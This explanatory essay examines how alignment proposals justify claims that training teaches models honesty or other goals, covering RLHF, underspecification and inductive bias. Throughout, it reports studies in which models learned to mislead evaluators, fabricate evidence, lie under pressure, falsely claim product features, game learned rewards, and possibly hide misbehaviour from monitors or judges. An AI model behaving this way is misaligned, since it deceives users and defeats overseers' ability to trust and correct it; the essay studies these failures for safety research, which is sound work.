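# Auditing AI alignment proposals for unsupported claims about what training teaches

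## What does it mean to claim that training on X teaches a model Y?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI alignment" to mean an AI system's tendency to use its abilities as people intend, or in keeping with their values or norms. An alignment proposal is a plan for bringing that about. Many such plans depend on a training claim, which states that training a model on X will make it learn Y, where Y is a concept or goal such as honesty, harmlessness or care for people. In a typical case, developers show people pairs of answers from a chatbot, ask which is more honest, and reward the chatbot for producing the sort of answer people choose. The answers come to look more honest, and the developers conclude that the model has learned honesty.

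The reward in this story went to answers that people judged honest, whether or not they were honest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar gap between answers that are correct and answers that people think are correct. They trained a language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward built from human judgments, and then gave paid evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The evaluators approved the model's answers 6.0 percentage points more often than before training, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick and fabricate evidence. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught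 more errors, but developers usually collect human feedback under time limits too.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. Developers feed the network inputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the outputs score a little better next time. Nobody writes a rule for honesty into the network. The training signal is whatever drives the weight adjustments, whether example answers, labels, documents or reward.

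*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as next-token prediction. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". Repeating this process over much of the internet produces a base model that continues text fluently and holds a great deal of information, but also makes things up and often ignores users' requests.

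The standard early example of the later stages of training is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began by fine-tuning the base model GPT-3, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. About 40 contractors helped assemble example answers for some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

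Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, followed. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training pushed down the quantity

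−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In the last step the chatbot answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm shifted the chatbot's weights towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

A contractor's opinion about honesty reaches the chatbot as one number for a whole answer, with no record of why the contractor liked the answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) formally models the resulting incentive. In its model, a human judge wants to find out which system is better informed, and a system is rewarded when the judge chooses it. Developers now also use rewards that a program can check, especially for mathematics and code, but there is no comparable answer key for honesty.

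Many developers started from a definition of honesty, restated in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), that asks a model to give accurate information, express suitable uncertainty, and convey its own capabilities, knowledge and internal state honestly. The last requirement concerns how the model's words relate to what goes on inside the network, but a contractor sees only the words. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing an output with the model's "belief", which they had no way to infer, so they measured truthfulness instead. Their model, InstructGPT, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a standard test. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the input contained, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Anthropic's researchers did not focus on honesty in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with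 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) because they thought methods other than pure human feedback might teach it better, though their models' scores on honesty tests also improved.

These papers claim less than "the model learned honesty", but the stronger claim tends to appear later. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often mistake truthfulness tests for honesty tests, so a model that merely knows more facts appears more honest.

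### Five things "it learned honesty" can mean

The phrase "it learned Y" covers at least five different claims.

1. Training fit: the model's outputs match Y on the training inputs and on others of the same kind.
2. Transfer: the outputs match Y on new kinds of input.
3. Readability: an observer can read Y off the network's internal activity.
4. Causal use: that internal activity causes the outputs.
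5. Goal: the model pursues Y, choosing what to do because it serves Y.

Each can hold while the next one fails, and honesty supplies an example every time.

Transfer concerns inputs that are out of distribution, meaning different in kind from those used in training. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement or a grant proposal in which the facts get in the way. They asked the same model about the same fact several times without pressure, took a consistent answer as its belief, and counted a lie whenever its statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests but still lied in response to these prompts. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more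 computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Outsiders cannot check how far these prompts differ from what the models saw in training, so calling this a failure of transfer is partly a guess.

Training can also carry over well to new situations, so it would be as wrong to assume that it never does as to assume that it always does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an honesty score under pressure of 93.53% for Claude Sonnet 4, against 56% and 60% for two small open models, counting only cases in which the model had a clear belief and made a clear statement. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English.

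A model might behave honestly on every kind of input without having a single internal representation of truth that an observer could identify. To look inside a network, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that uses the network's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the network treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a network could track truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers. As weak evidence, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the pattern of activity marking truth seemed to differ between positive and negated sentences about cities. Such a network could answer reliably, but an observer could infer little about one domain from a probe reading that works in another.

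The easiest of these failures to overlook is when information can be read from a model but plays no causal role in its behavior, because a successful probe looks like a discovery. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants in a simulated shop, where the assistant has information about whether a product has the feature a customer wants and the customer sees only the price. The paper compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the model's information showed that the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it gave each option. They concluded that the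 model had become less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it".

A multiple-choice question is an indirect way to examine a network's internal state, and some link between facts and claims remained after the training. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Still, the model had information about the truth available, and that information had much less influence on what it said than before.

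Several philosophers and researchers therefore ask for more than a readable signal. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a state that merely carries information about the world from a belief, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines a representation partly by its causal role in behaviour. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports activity in a model's middle and later computations that predicts whether the model will class a sentence as coherent. It concludes that calling this structure a "concept" requires evidence that it works under new rules, holds up across domains and models, and plays a causal role in the judgment. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, replaced activity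 that seemed to mark a statement as true with activity that seemed to mark it as false, and checked whether the model's verdicts got worse.

Even if such an intervention succeeds, and the network demonstrably uses an internal record of what is true when it answers, it may not be aiming at honesty. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs make a deceiver more effective as well as a truth-teller. A chatbot that pursued approval would use the same record to tell the truth where raters could check and to choose a falsehood they would accept where they could not. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* illustrates the distinction with an agent that cares about getting high evaluations for its diamond-making plans. Such an agent does not thereby care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner does not think that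 training by reward must produce an agent of this sort. On this view, reward instills habits of computation in a network, and which goals result is a separate question of fact.

### Rival concepts and the cases that separate them

The intended concept is the Y that the designers want the model to learn. A rival concept is a different rule that fits the same training signal about as well. Rivals to honesty include "say what raters will judge honest", "say what is accurate" and "sound unsure". The last of these has turned up in practice. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) notes that training for honesty has in some cases led models to add more "unsure" wording, which need not reflect how confident the model is. Researchers use the term "underspecification" when a training signal fits several concepts without distinguishing among them.

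A separating case is an input for which the intended concept and a rival concept imply different outputs. For example, a question about a misconception that most raters share can separate honesty from rater approval, because the raters would approve an answer that repeats their mistake over an honest one.

Probes also need test cases that separate truth from rival rules, since a probe is itself a trained model and its designers are making a claim about what training taught it. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, on datasets that contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, and it stayed poor even after the probes were trained on some other negated sentences.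 The rule the probes had learned reliably matched truth only on sentences without negations. Negations are easy to add, but in a later paper Herrmann and Levinstein expect other rivals, such as "true and easy to verify online", to be harder to distinguish from truth, because researchers can only train and test on facts that are already settled.

In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit, when asked, that an earlier answer was false, and this made the models more honest in other settings. The models could have learned to admit what they believe is false or to admit what is actually false. Ordinary data of this kind fits both equally well, because the model also takes the false answers to be false. To separate the two, the researchers collected hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten trials, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Training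 on admissions that matched the facts but not the model's apparent belief mostly eliminated the wider gain in honesty, while training on admissions that matched the belief but not the facts kept much, but not all, of it. "Belief" here means only the answer the model keeps giving. Even so, the two concepts predicted different results and the experiment favoured the intended one, which is a kind of evidence that a rise in approval ratings cannot provide.

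### What an audit does

An audit of an alignment proposal begins by finding the step from "we train on X" to "the model has Y". Authors do not always state this step, although some now give a training goal, which describes the model they hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why they expect training to produce that model and not another.

The auditor then asks which of the five meanings the rest of the plan needs. Training fit may be enough for a shopping assistant that will only get questions like those it was trained on. If people will rely on a model's reports about work they cannot check, the plan needs transfer. A plan that lets a system act unsupervised for long periods probably needs honesty to be among the system's goals.

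The last question is what evidence supports the step from X to Y. Very often the evidence supports only a claim about training fit. The main measure of InstructGPT's success was how contractors rated its answers to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Those ratings are sound evidence about such prompts but little evidence about how a model behaves under pressure to lie. The same questions apply to pessimistic claims. "A model rewarded for approval will come to want approval" is also a training claim, about a goal, and anyone who makes it should provide the same kind of evidence.

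## Why does a training signal not settle which concept is learned?

If two concepts give the same output on every training input, training on those inputs cannot favour one over the other, however many examples there are. If a network still learns one concept and not the other, the cause is the network's design, its earlier training, or chance.

### The odds on two concepts

Consider a model that answers factual questions and a grader who labels the answers. The intended concept is "give the true answer". A rival concept is "give the answer the grader believes", which is the central worry in research on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). Suppose an observer is trying to work out which concept lies behind the labels, and starts out thinking the intended concept four times as likely as the rival. By Bayes' rule, the observer updates those odds after each label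 as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(label | "true answer") / P(label | "grader's belief").

When the grader gets a question right, its answer is the true answer, so both concepts give the label the same probability and the fraction equals 1. The odds are therefore still 4 to 1 after 10,000 such questions.

Suppose the training data also includes three separating cases, here yes-or-no questions on which the grader holds a false belief, and that 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random. If somebody with an answer key labels the three questions correctly, each label has a probability of 0.9 under "true answer" and 0.1 under "grader's belief". Each label multiplies the odds in favour of "true answer" by 9, and the three together raise them to 4 × 729, or 2,916 to 1. If the mistaken grader labels the questions instead, each label divides the odds by 9, and the three together lower them to about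 1 to 182. The three examples therefore affect the odds more than the other 10,000 do, and they favour the wrong concept if whoever supplies the labels shares the grader's mistake.

The Bayesian calculation illustrates only the logic. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, does not assign probabilities to candidate concepts, and a real network might fail to learn from three unusual examples or memorize them as exceptions.

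Still, a larger number of examples that fit only one of the possible rules can determine which rule a real network learns, even if that rule is wrong. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned to turn statements into questions. Its 100,000 training examples fitted two rules equally well, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and the correct English rule, "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". The researchers then added 10,000 examples that fitted only the first-verb rule. After a few thousand training steps, the model's accuracy on sentences that require the English rule settled at 0%.

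### What a reward does to the weights

The mathematics of training by reward has no place for a concept either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds its account of the main algorithms around one formula, the policy-gradient update:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, and Δθ is the change to make to them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The state sₜ is the text so far, and the action aₜ is the token that the model produced next, although many implementations treat a whole answer as one action. The model, with its current weights, gave that action the probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Ψₜ is a number that scores how well things turned out, often relative to the average. The update makes the action more likely if Ψₜ is positive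 and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each of two answers, A and B, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It gives A a probability of 30% and produces A. With Ψ = +1 and a step size of 0.5, one update raises the probability of A to about 46%. With Ψ = −1, the probability falls to about 18%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the method to learning from labelled examples, with the model's own actions as the labels and the outcome determining the weight of each one.

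Reward enters the update only as a weight on actions the model has already taken. A grader who rewards truth and a grader who rewards agreement with their own beliefs will give exactly the same rewards if those beliefs are correct about everything the model writes during training. Two training runs, one with each grader, will then end with the same weights if they begin with the same weights and use the same random choices, so the graders' different reasons have no effect on what the model learns.

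### Does the reward have to resemble the goal?

Many alignment researchers have divided the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment originally meant matching the loss function, the score that training lowers, to what the designers intend. Inner alignment meant matching the trained system's own objective to that loss function. Evan Hubinger later restated both in terms of a training goal and a training rationale. In his version, outer alignment is finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing it would be desirable, and inner alignment is finding a training rationale that produces a model that does optimize it.

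Alex Turner argues against this division in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. His main point, which follows from the update formula, is that loss and reward supply a series of changes that carve circuits into a network, much as a chisel carves a statue. A reward does not have to express the final goal, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. For example, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not care about lifted paws as such, but the treat helps build the habit the trainer wants.

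Turner also thinks that outer alignment and inner alignment are each harder than the problem they are meant to simplify. Outer alignment would require an objective with no errors that a very capable system could exploit, and Turner points out that nobody has written one even for making diamonds. Inner alignment would require the system to care about that objective and nothing else. Turner argues that people do not work this way. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not trying to trigger the brain's reward circuitry, even though past rewards helped form the soldier's loyalties.

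The claim about how updates work is sound because it restates the formula. The argument from humans is weaker evidence about language models because it relies on a disputed account of how people acquire values and on a similarity between brains and artificial networks.

People who use the outer/inner division defend it in different ways. Paul Christiano, in an interview that Turner quotes, uses the terms mostly for one plan, which is to develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. He does not think that one can generally label the parts of a system "outer" and "inner". Others use the division as a checklist for finding flaws in a proposal. Rohin Shah has likened the idea that training "optimizes the network for reward" to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's picture to quantum mechanics. The simpler idea is easier to reason with, but people who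 use it should know that it fails in some cases.

Some critics accept that reward acts like a chisel, shaping a system without fixing what it ends up valuing, and conclude that developers have less control than they supposed. Others reply that the reward must at least be accurate in the situations that come up in training. A grader who mistakes cubic zirconia for diamonds will reinforce an interest in something other than diamonds.

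The gloomier reply seems right about where the difficulty now lies. Turner himself describes the central problem as predicting how outside signals, such as a reward for making someone smile, become motives inside the system. On his account, we can't infer that a system's goals will be bad because the reward is imperfect, or that they will be good because the reward is perfect. His prediction in "Reward is not the optimization target" that trained systems probably will not mainly pursue reward also needs separate evidence.

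### What favours one concept over another

The worked example began with odds of 4 to 1 and did not explain where they came from. Philosophers faced the same problem long before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes Goodman's "new riddle of induction", in which every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. All the emeralds examined before t are therefore grue as well as green. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

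Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we treat as basic, so the time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that it is a fake concept. Goodman illustrated this by defining "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", blue before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment is a fact about human habits, and a network need not share them, though one that has read a large part of the internet may well pick up many of them.

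In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a related mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms. He showed that every learning method does equally well on inputs outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible rules relating inputs to correct outputs, with equal weight on each rule. For example, suppose that objects have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of object, and that an unknown rule sorts these kinds into two classes. A learner sees the correct class for six kinds. There are four ways to classify the remaining two, and if all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average.

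The theorem implies that a learner can do well on new inputs only if it has an inductive bias that suits the problem. An inductive bias is a tendency to settle on some rules rather than others given the same data. The theorem does not make learning hopeless, because real problems are not spread evenly over all possible rules.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied this tendency in models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first-verb rule and the English rule both produce the right question. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule wrongly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers trained models only on ambiguous examples like the first, using 50 random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights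 and the order of the data.) Every model scored 100% on new ambiguous examples.

The difference lay in a side task in which the models copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", all 50 models failed to learn the English rule. When all of them had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. The copying task never showed which verb to move in a question. Qin and colleagues suggest that it had this effect because, in sentences with such clauses, a model can predict the next word more efficiently by tracking the sentence's tree structure than by tracking nearby words. Data that doesn't distinguish between two rules on the task of interest can therefore still affect which one a network favours.

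The order in which a network learns things also matters. Early in training, language models often rely on short runs of neighbouring words, and other researchers had found that transformers can switch from a rule like the first-verb one to a tree-based one if trained for long enough. Which rule a network has learned may therefore depend on when the developers stopped training. In some of Qin and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the separating cases swung up and down throughout training while accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed steady, so the usual test did not reveal the change.

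Modern models learn a great deal before fine-tuning, and this earlier learning might break such ties. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale by training models on one language and then on English. The English text was compatible with both the rule that verbs agree with their subject and the rule that they agree with the nearest noun. In one condition, half of the earlier text favoured the subject rule. In the other, the earlier text was as ambiguous as the English.

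The earlier evidence helped a little. When the first language was also English, accuracy on a test of separating cases rose from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing would score 50%. It rose by 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German and by 0.5 when it was Japanese. When the researchers gave the two stages separate vocabularies, the benefit clearly did not carry over, even from English to English. The models were small and trained on 50 million tokens at each stage, so a current language model may transfer far more. Still, the fact that a model already knows the right concept is not enough to show that ambiguous training will lead the model to use it.

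The variety of training data can matter as much as the amount. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that Kawata and colleagues found a sharp threshold in what transformers learn. Networks trained on low-variety data learned a shortcut based on position, while those trained on high-variety data learned to look items up by their content, which also worked out of distribution.

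### Equal scores, different models

The standard treatment of underspecification is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can detect the problem by training the same model several times and changing only the seed.

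Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate, S the number of people still susceptible, N the population, and D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 20. In the first epidemic about 23% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 58%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start determined which forecast came out.

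The same thing happened with neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In a language task, models that had to work out whom a pronoun referred to all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Yet the correlation between their answers on specially written sentences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

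Later work has studied this variation in the models' internal activity. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw a city's coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining four cities, which were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. They tested each model on groups that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and the median model reached 89% accuracy on unmixed groups. On mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%.

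Yang and Park traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. They trained two models that did badly to reproduce the internal activity of one that did well, which raised their accuracy on mixed groups to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs brought no such gain, even though their outputs became more like that model's. Yang and Park also saw a comparable benefit from copying internal activity in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. An auditor should therefore be slow to conclude that two models share concepts because they give nearly the same answers.

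What larger models learn appears to depend less on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layer of a language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. On one mixture, copies of a model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one that learned the multiple-choice format and one that scored near 0%. Copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions grow more alike late in training, whereas smaller models' predictions never reconverge.

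Runs can also agree on the wrong concept. Without the helpful copying task, all 50 of Qin and colleagues' models failed to learn the English rule. Retraining with new seeds exposes underspecification when a network's inductive bias is weak. If the bias is strong and favours a rival concept, every run will learn that concept, and only cases where the rival and intended concepts give different answers will reveal the error.

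### When data can identify a concept

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would pin it down. Recent work states conditions under which this holds for the concepts inside a generative model, a network that produces data such as images. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, assume that each observation X arises as

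X = f(Z) + noise,

where Z is a list of hidden factors, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and f is an unknown function that turns the factors into data. They point out that two different functions can produce exactly the same data. In one, the first factor controls colour and the second size; in the other, the first controls shape and the second horizontal position. A simple way to construct a pair of this kind is to rotate the factors before applying f. A rotation leaves a round cloud of random points looking the same, so the data does not change, but each factor now controls a mixture of what several factors controlled before.

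The ambiguity disappears if the training data comes from several environments, each of which shifts the average of one known factor, because a rotated version would then predict the wrong change in the data. Aragam and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, a suitable network trained this way can generate data for shifts and combinations of factors absent from its training data. With 20 factors, 21 environments are enough to cover about a million combinations.

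The proof needs strong assumptions. Together, the environments must shift every factor, and each must supply a fair share of the data. The function f must not stretch or shrink distances without limit, and training must find a nearly optimal fit. No one has a complete list of the factors behind a chatbot's answers, let alone a way to shift them one at a time. For honesty, a rough equivalent would be training data in which the truth and the grader's belief each change while the other stays fixed, all labeled by someone who knows the truth. Developers can build such data only for settled facts, by choosing questions that their graders tend to get wrong.

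## How do published alignment proposals justify what they say training will teach?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed that anyone with a plan for building a safe AI system should write it as a "training story", with a training goal and a training rationale. The goal is "a mechanistic description of the model you hope to train" (quoted in Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*), so it has to cover how the model would work internally as well as how it would behave.

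The rationale is the reason to expect training to produce the intended model, and it contains constraints and nudges. Constraints are what any model must do to score well in training. Many different models can usually satisfy them, including models that have learned a rival concept. Nudges are reasons to expect one of those models over the rest, so a plan without nudges doesn't address this underspecification.

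One proposal is to train many AI agents together in simulated worlds that reward cooperation. The agents must cooperate during training, but nobody has described an internal algorithm that would keep them cooperating elsewhere, so the proposal has no real training goal. "STEM AI", a proposal to train a system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, has the same problem. Leaving people out of the subject matter weakly discourages the system from forming a concept of people it could deceive, but the proposal does not describe the model that should result. Rewards for cooperation and narrow training data might still help as parts of a better plan.

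OpenAI's 2022 plan was to train a language model to do alignment research, with other AI systems helping people to judge its work. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* finds that the plan describes how the model should behave but not what would generate that behaviour. The main factor nudging training towards the intended model is that the assistant would be "narrow", but the essay doubts that a system able to advance alignment research would be narrow in any useful sense. It concedes that criticising the plan for not saying what would generate the behaviour may be harsh, since the assistant's purpose is to help answer questions that nobody can answer yet.

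No one can give a full mechanistic description of a current language model, so an audit that required one would fail every plan. A more useful audit would require a plan to state which of the five senses of "learned" it needs (training fit, transfer, readability, causal use or goal) and give a reason to expect learning in that sense.

### The reasons people give

The weakest justification is a descriptive name. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers gave their programs and data structures names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince colleagues that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

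Turner lists modern AI terms that he considers misleading, including "reward", "agent", "optimization pressure" and "reasoning model". "Reward" suggests something a system wants, but in the policy-gradient update it is a weight on past actions. The name of the training method "self-other overlap" may mislead in the same way, since it comes from a pattern that neuroscientists link to empathy. Turner thinks much of the case for expecting AI accidents depends on words like these.

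Several alignment researchers replied that the terms do little harm to people who know the mechanics. Someone who says "expectation" to mean a weighted average, for example, is not confused. If a loaded word has led to a bad conclusion, a critic can restate the argument in neutral words and show where it fails. One of the researchers tried this on a well-known argument that training by reward could end in an AI takeover, and judged the argument just as strong with "reward" replaced by "whatever led to reinforcement".

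Restating a claim in neutral words also works for optimistic claims. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a training method meant "to teach the system to be honest", and later define honesty as "outputting correct answers". Their claim, restated, is that the method teaches a system to give correct answers. This claim is useful and they argue for it at length, but it is about truthfulness, which Ren and colleagues warn against mistaking for honesty.

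Analogies with people are better evidence than names, because people are at least an example of successful learning. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They base this on the intuition that learning intentions is "easy enough that most humans can do it". They add that machines have already learned concepts that nobody can define, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs.

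The human case shows that some learners can infer people's intentions from their behaviour. But children have human inductive biases, and the essay *We successfully chisel out aligned kids because we understand their inductive biases well* attributes parents' success to knowing those biases. Leike and colleagues themselves warn that agents without human biases may solve tasks in surprising ways, however much labelled data they get. Knowing what people want also doesn't guarantee helping them get it, since con artists use the same knowledge to exploit people. The analogy supports a claim about what a model can know, but a plan may also need a claim about what the model will do with that knowledge.

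Pessimists also argue by analogy. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares training with natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented condoms. Unlike natural selection, which had no foresight, developers can examine a model partway through training and change course. Soares accepts that this ability gives developers a better chance but doesn't think current proposals make good use of it.

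Proposals more often cite good behaviour on tests as support. Leike and colleagues point to agents that trained successfully on learned rewards in Atari games, simple grid worlds and simulated movement tasks as signs that "reward gaming can be avoided in practice". Reward gaming means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. They also reproduce a result from Ibarz and colleagues that shows how limited such a success may be. Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the reward model's estimate of the agent's play rose over time while the real game score collapsed.

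Test results are even weaker as evidence about a model's goals. Soares argues that a language model's skill with moral dilemmas is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is, because training can teach correct answers to moral questions as it can to any others. That seems right if the plan needs a model that pursues what is moral, but if it only needs one that gives sensible moral advice on ordinary questions, test results are direct evidence of that ability.

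Some proposals appeal to simplicity. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* includes a training story for a system that predicts and has no aims of its own. The story relies on "an inductive bias towards simplicity". On this account, the simplest algorithm a large network can run that predicts the training data well would be a plain predictor using concepts people understand. Such a bias is at least a real influence on what training produces, and the story openly depends on this account being true.

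However, a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, as "green" and "grue" illustrate, and nobody knows in much detail what counts as simple for a large network. A bias towards simplicity may also favour the wrong rule. For example, "move the first verb" looks simpler than the correct English rule, which Qin and colleagues' models did not learn without a helpful side task. The argument that a scheming model would be simpler than a sincere one has the same problem, and without measurements of the inductive bias, simplicity arguments on either side are guesses.

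Other proposals rely on checks during training. The training story for a pure predictor has developers use tools to look inside the network as it trains, so that they can stop if it starts to pursue aims. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire, a company that develops such tools, argues more broadly for measuring what a network is learning and correcting it during training. It compares ordinary training to an "open loop control system", which acts without measuring its results, like a heater on a timer.

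An internal check could in principle separate two concepts that give identical outputs on all the training data, which grading the outputs cannot do. But if developers use the check to correct the model, it becomes part of the training signal, and passing the check becomes a new rival to the intended concept. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, that if training against an AI judge seems to eliminate bad behaviour, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. They advise developers to keep some techniques out of training and use them only to test the finished model. They add that even picking the saved version of a model that sets off a monitor least often could favour models that hide their behaviour, though they expect this effect to be minor.

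Leike and colleagues suggested that alignment might be easier for systems that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because the user would have less to teach them. This argument still needs evidence that training can make a model act on the concepts it has.

### Reward modelling

Leike and colleagues propose reward modelling, which trains an agent on scores from a reward model that has learned from people's feedback. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in much the same way. Leike and colleagues hope this method will remove a whole class of failures, including agents that resist being switched off and agents that do irreversible damage while pursuing a goal. They say the system should learn the correct reward function "if we can provide the right data and the reward model generalizes correctly". But to generalize correctly, the reward model must have learned the intended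 concept and not a rival, so the condition includes most of what the proposal has to establish.

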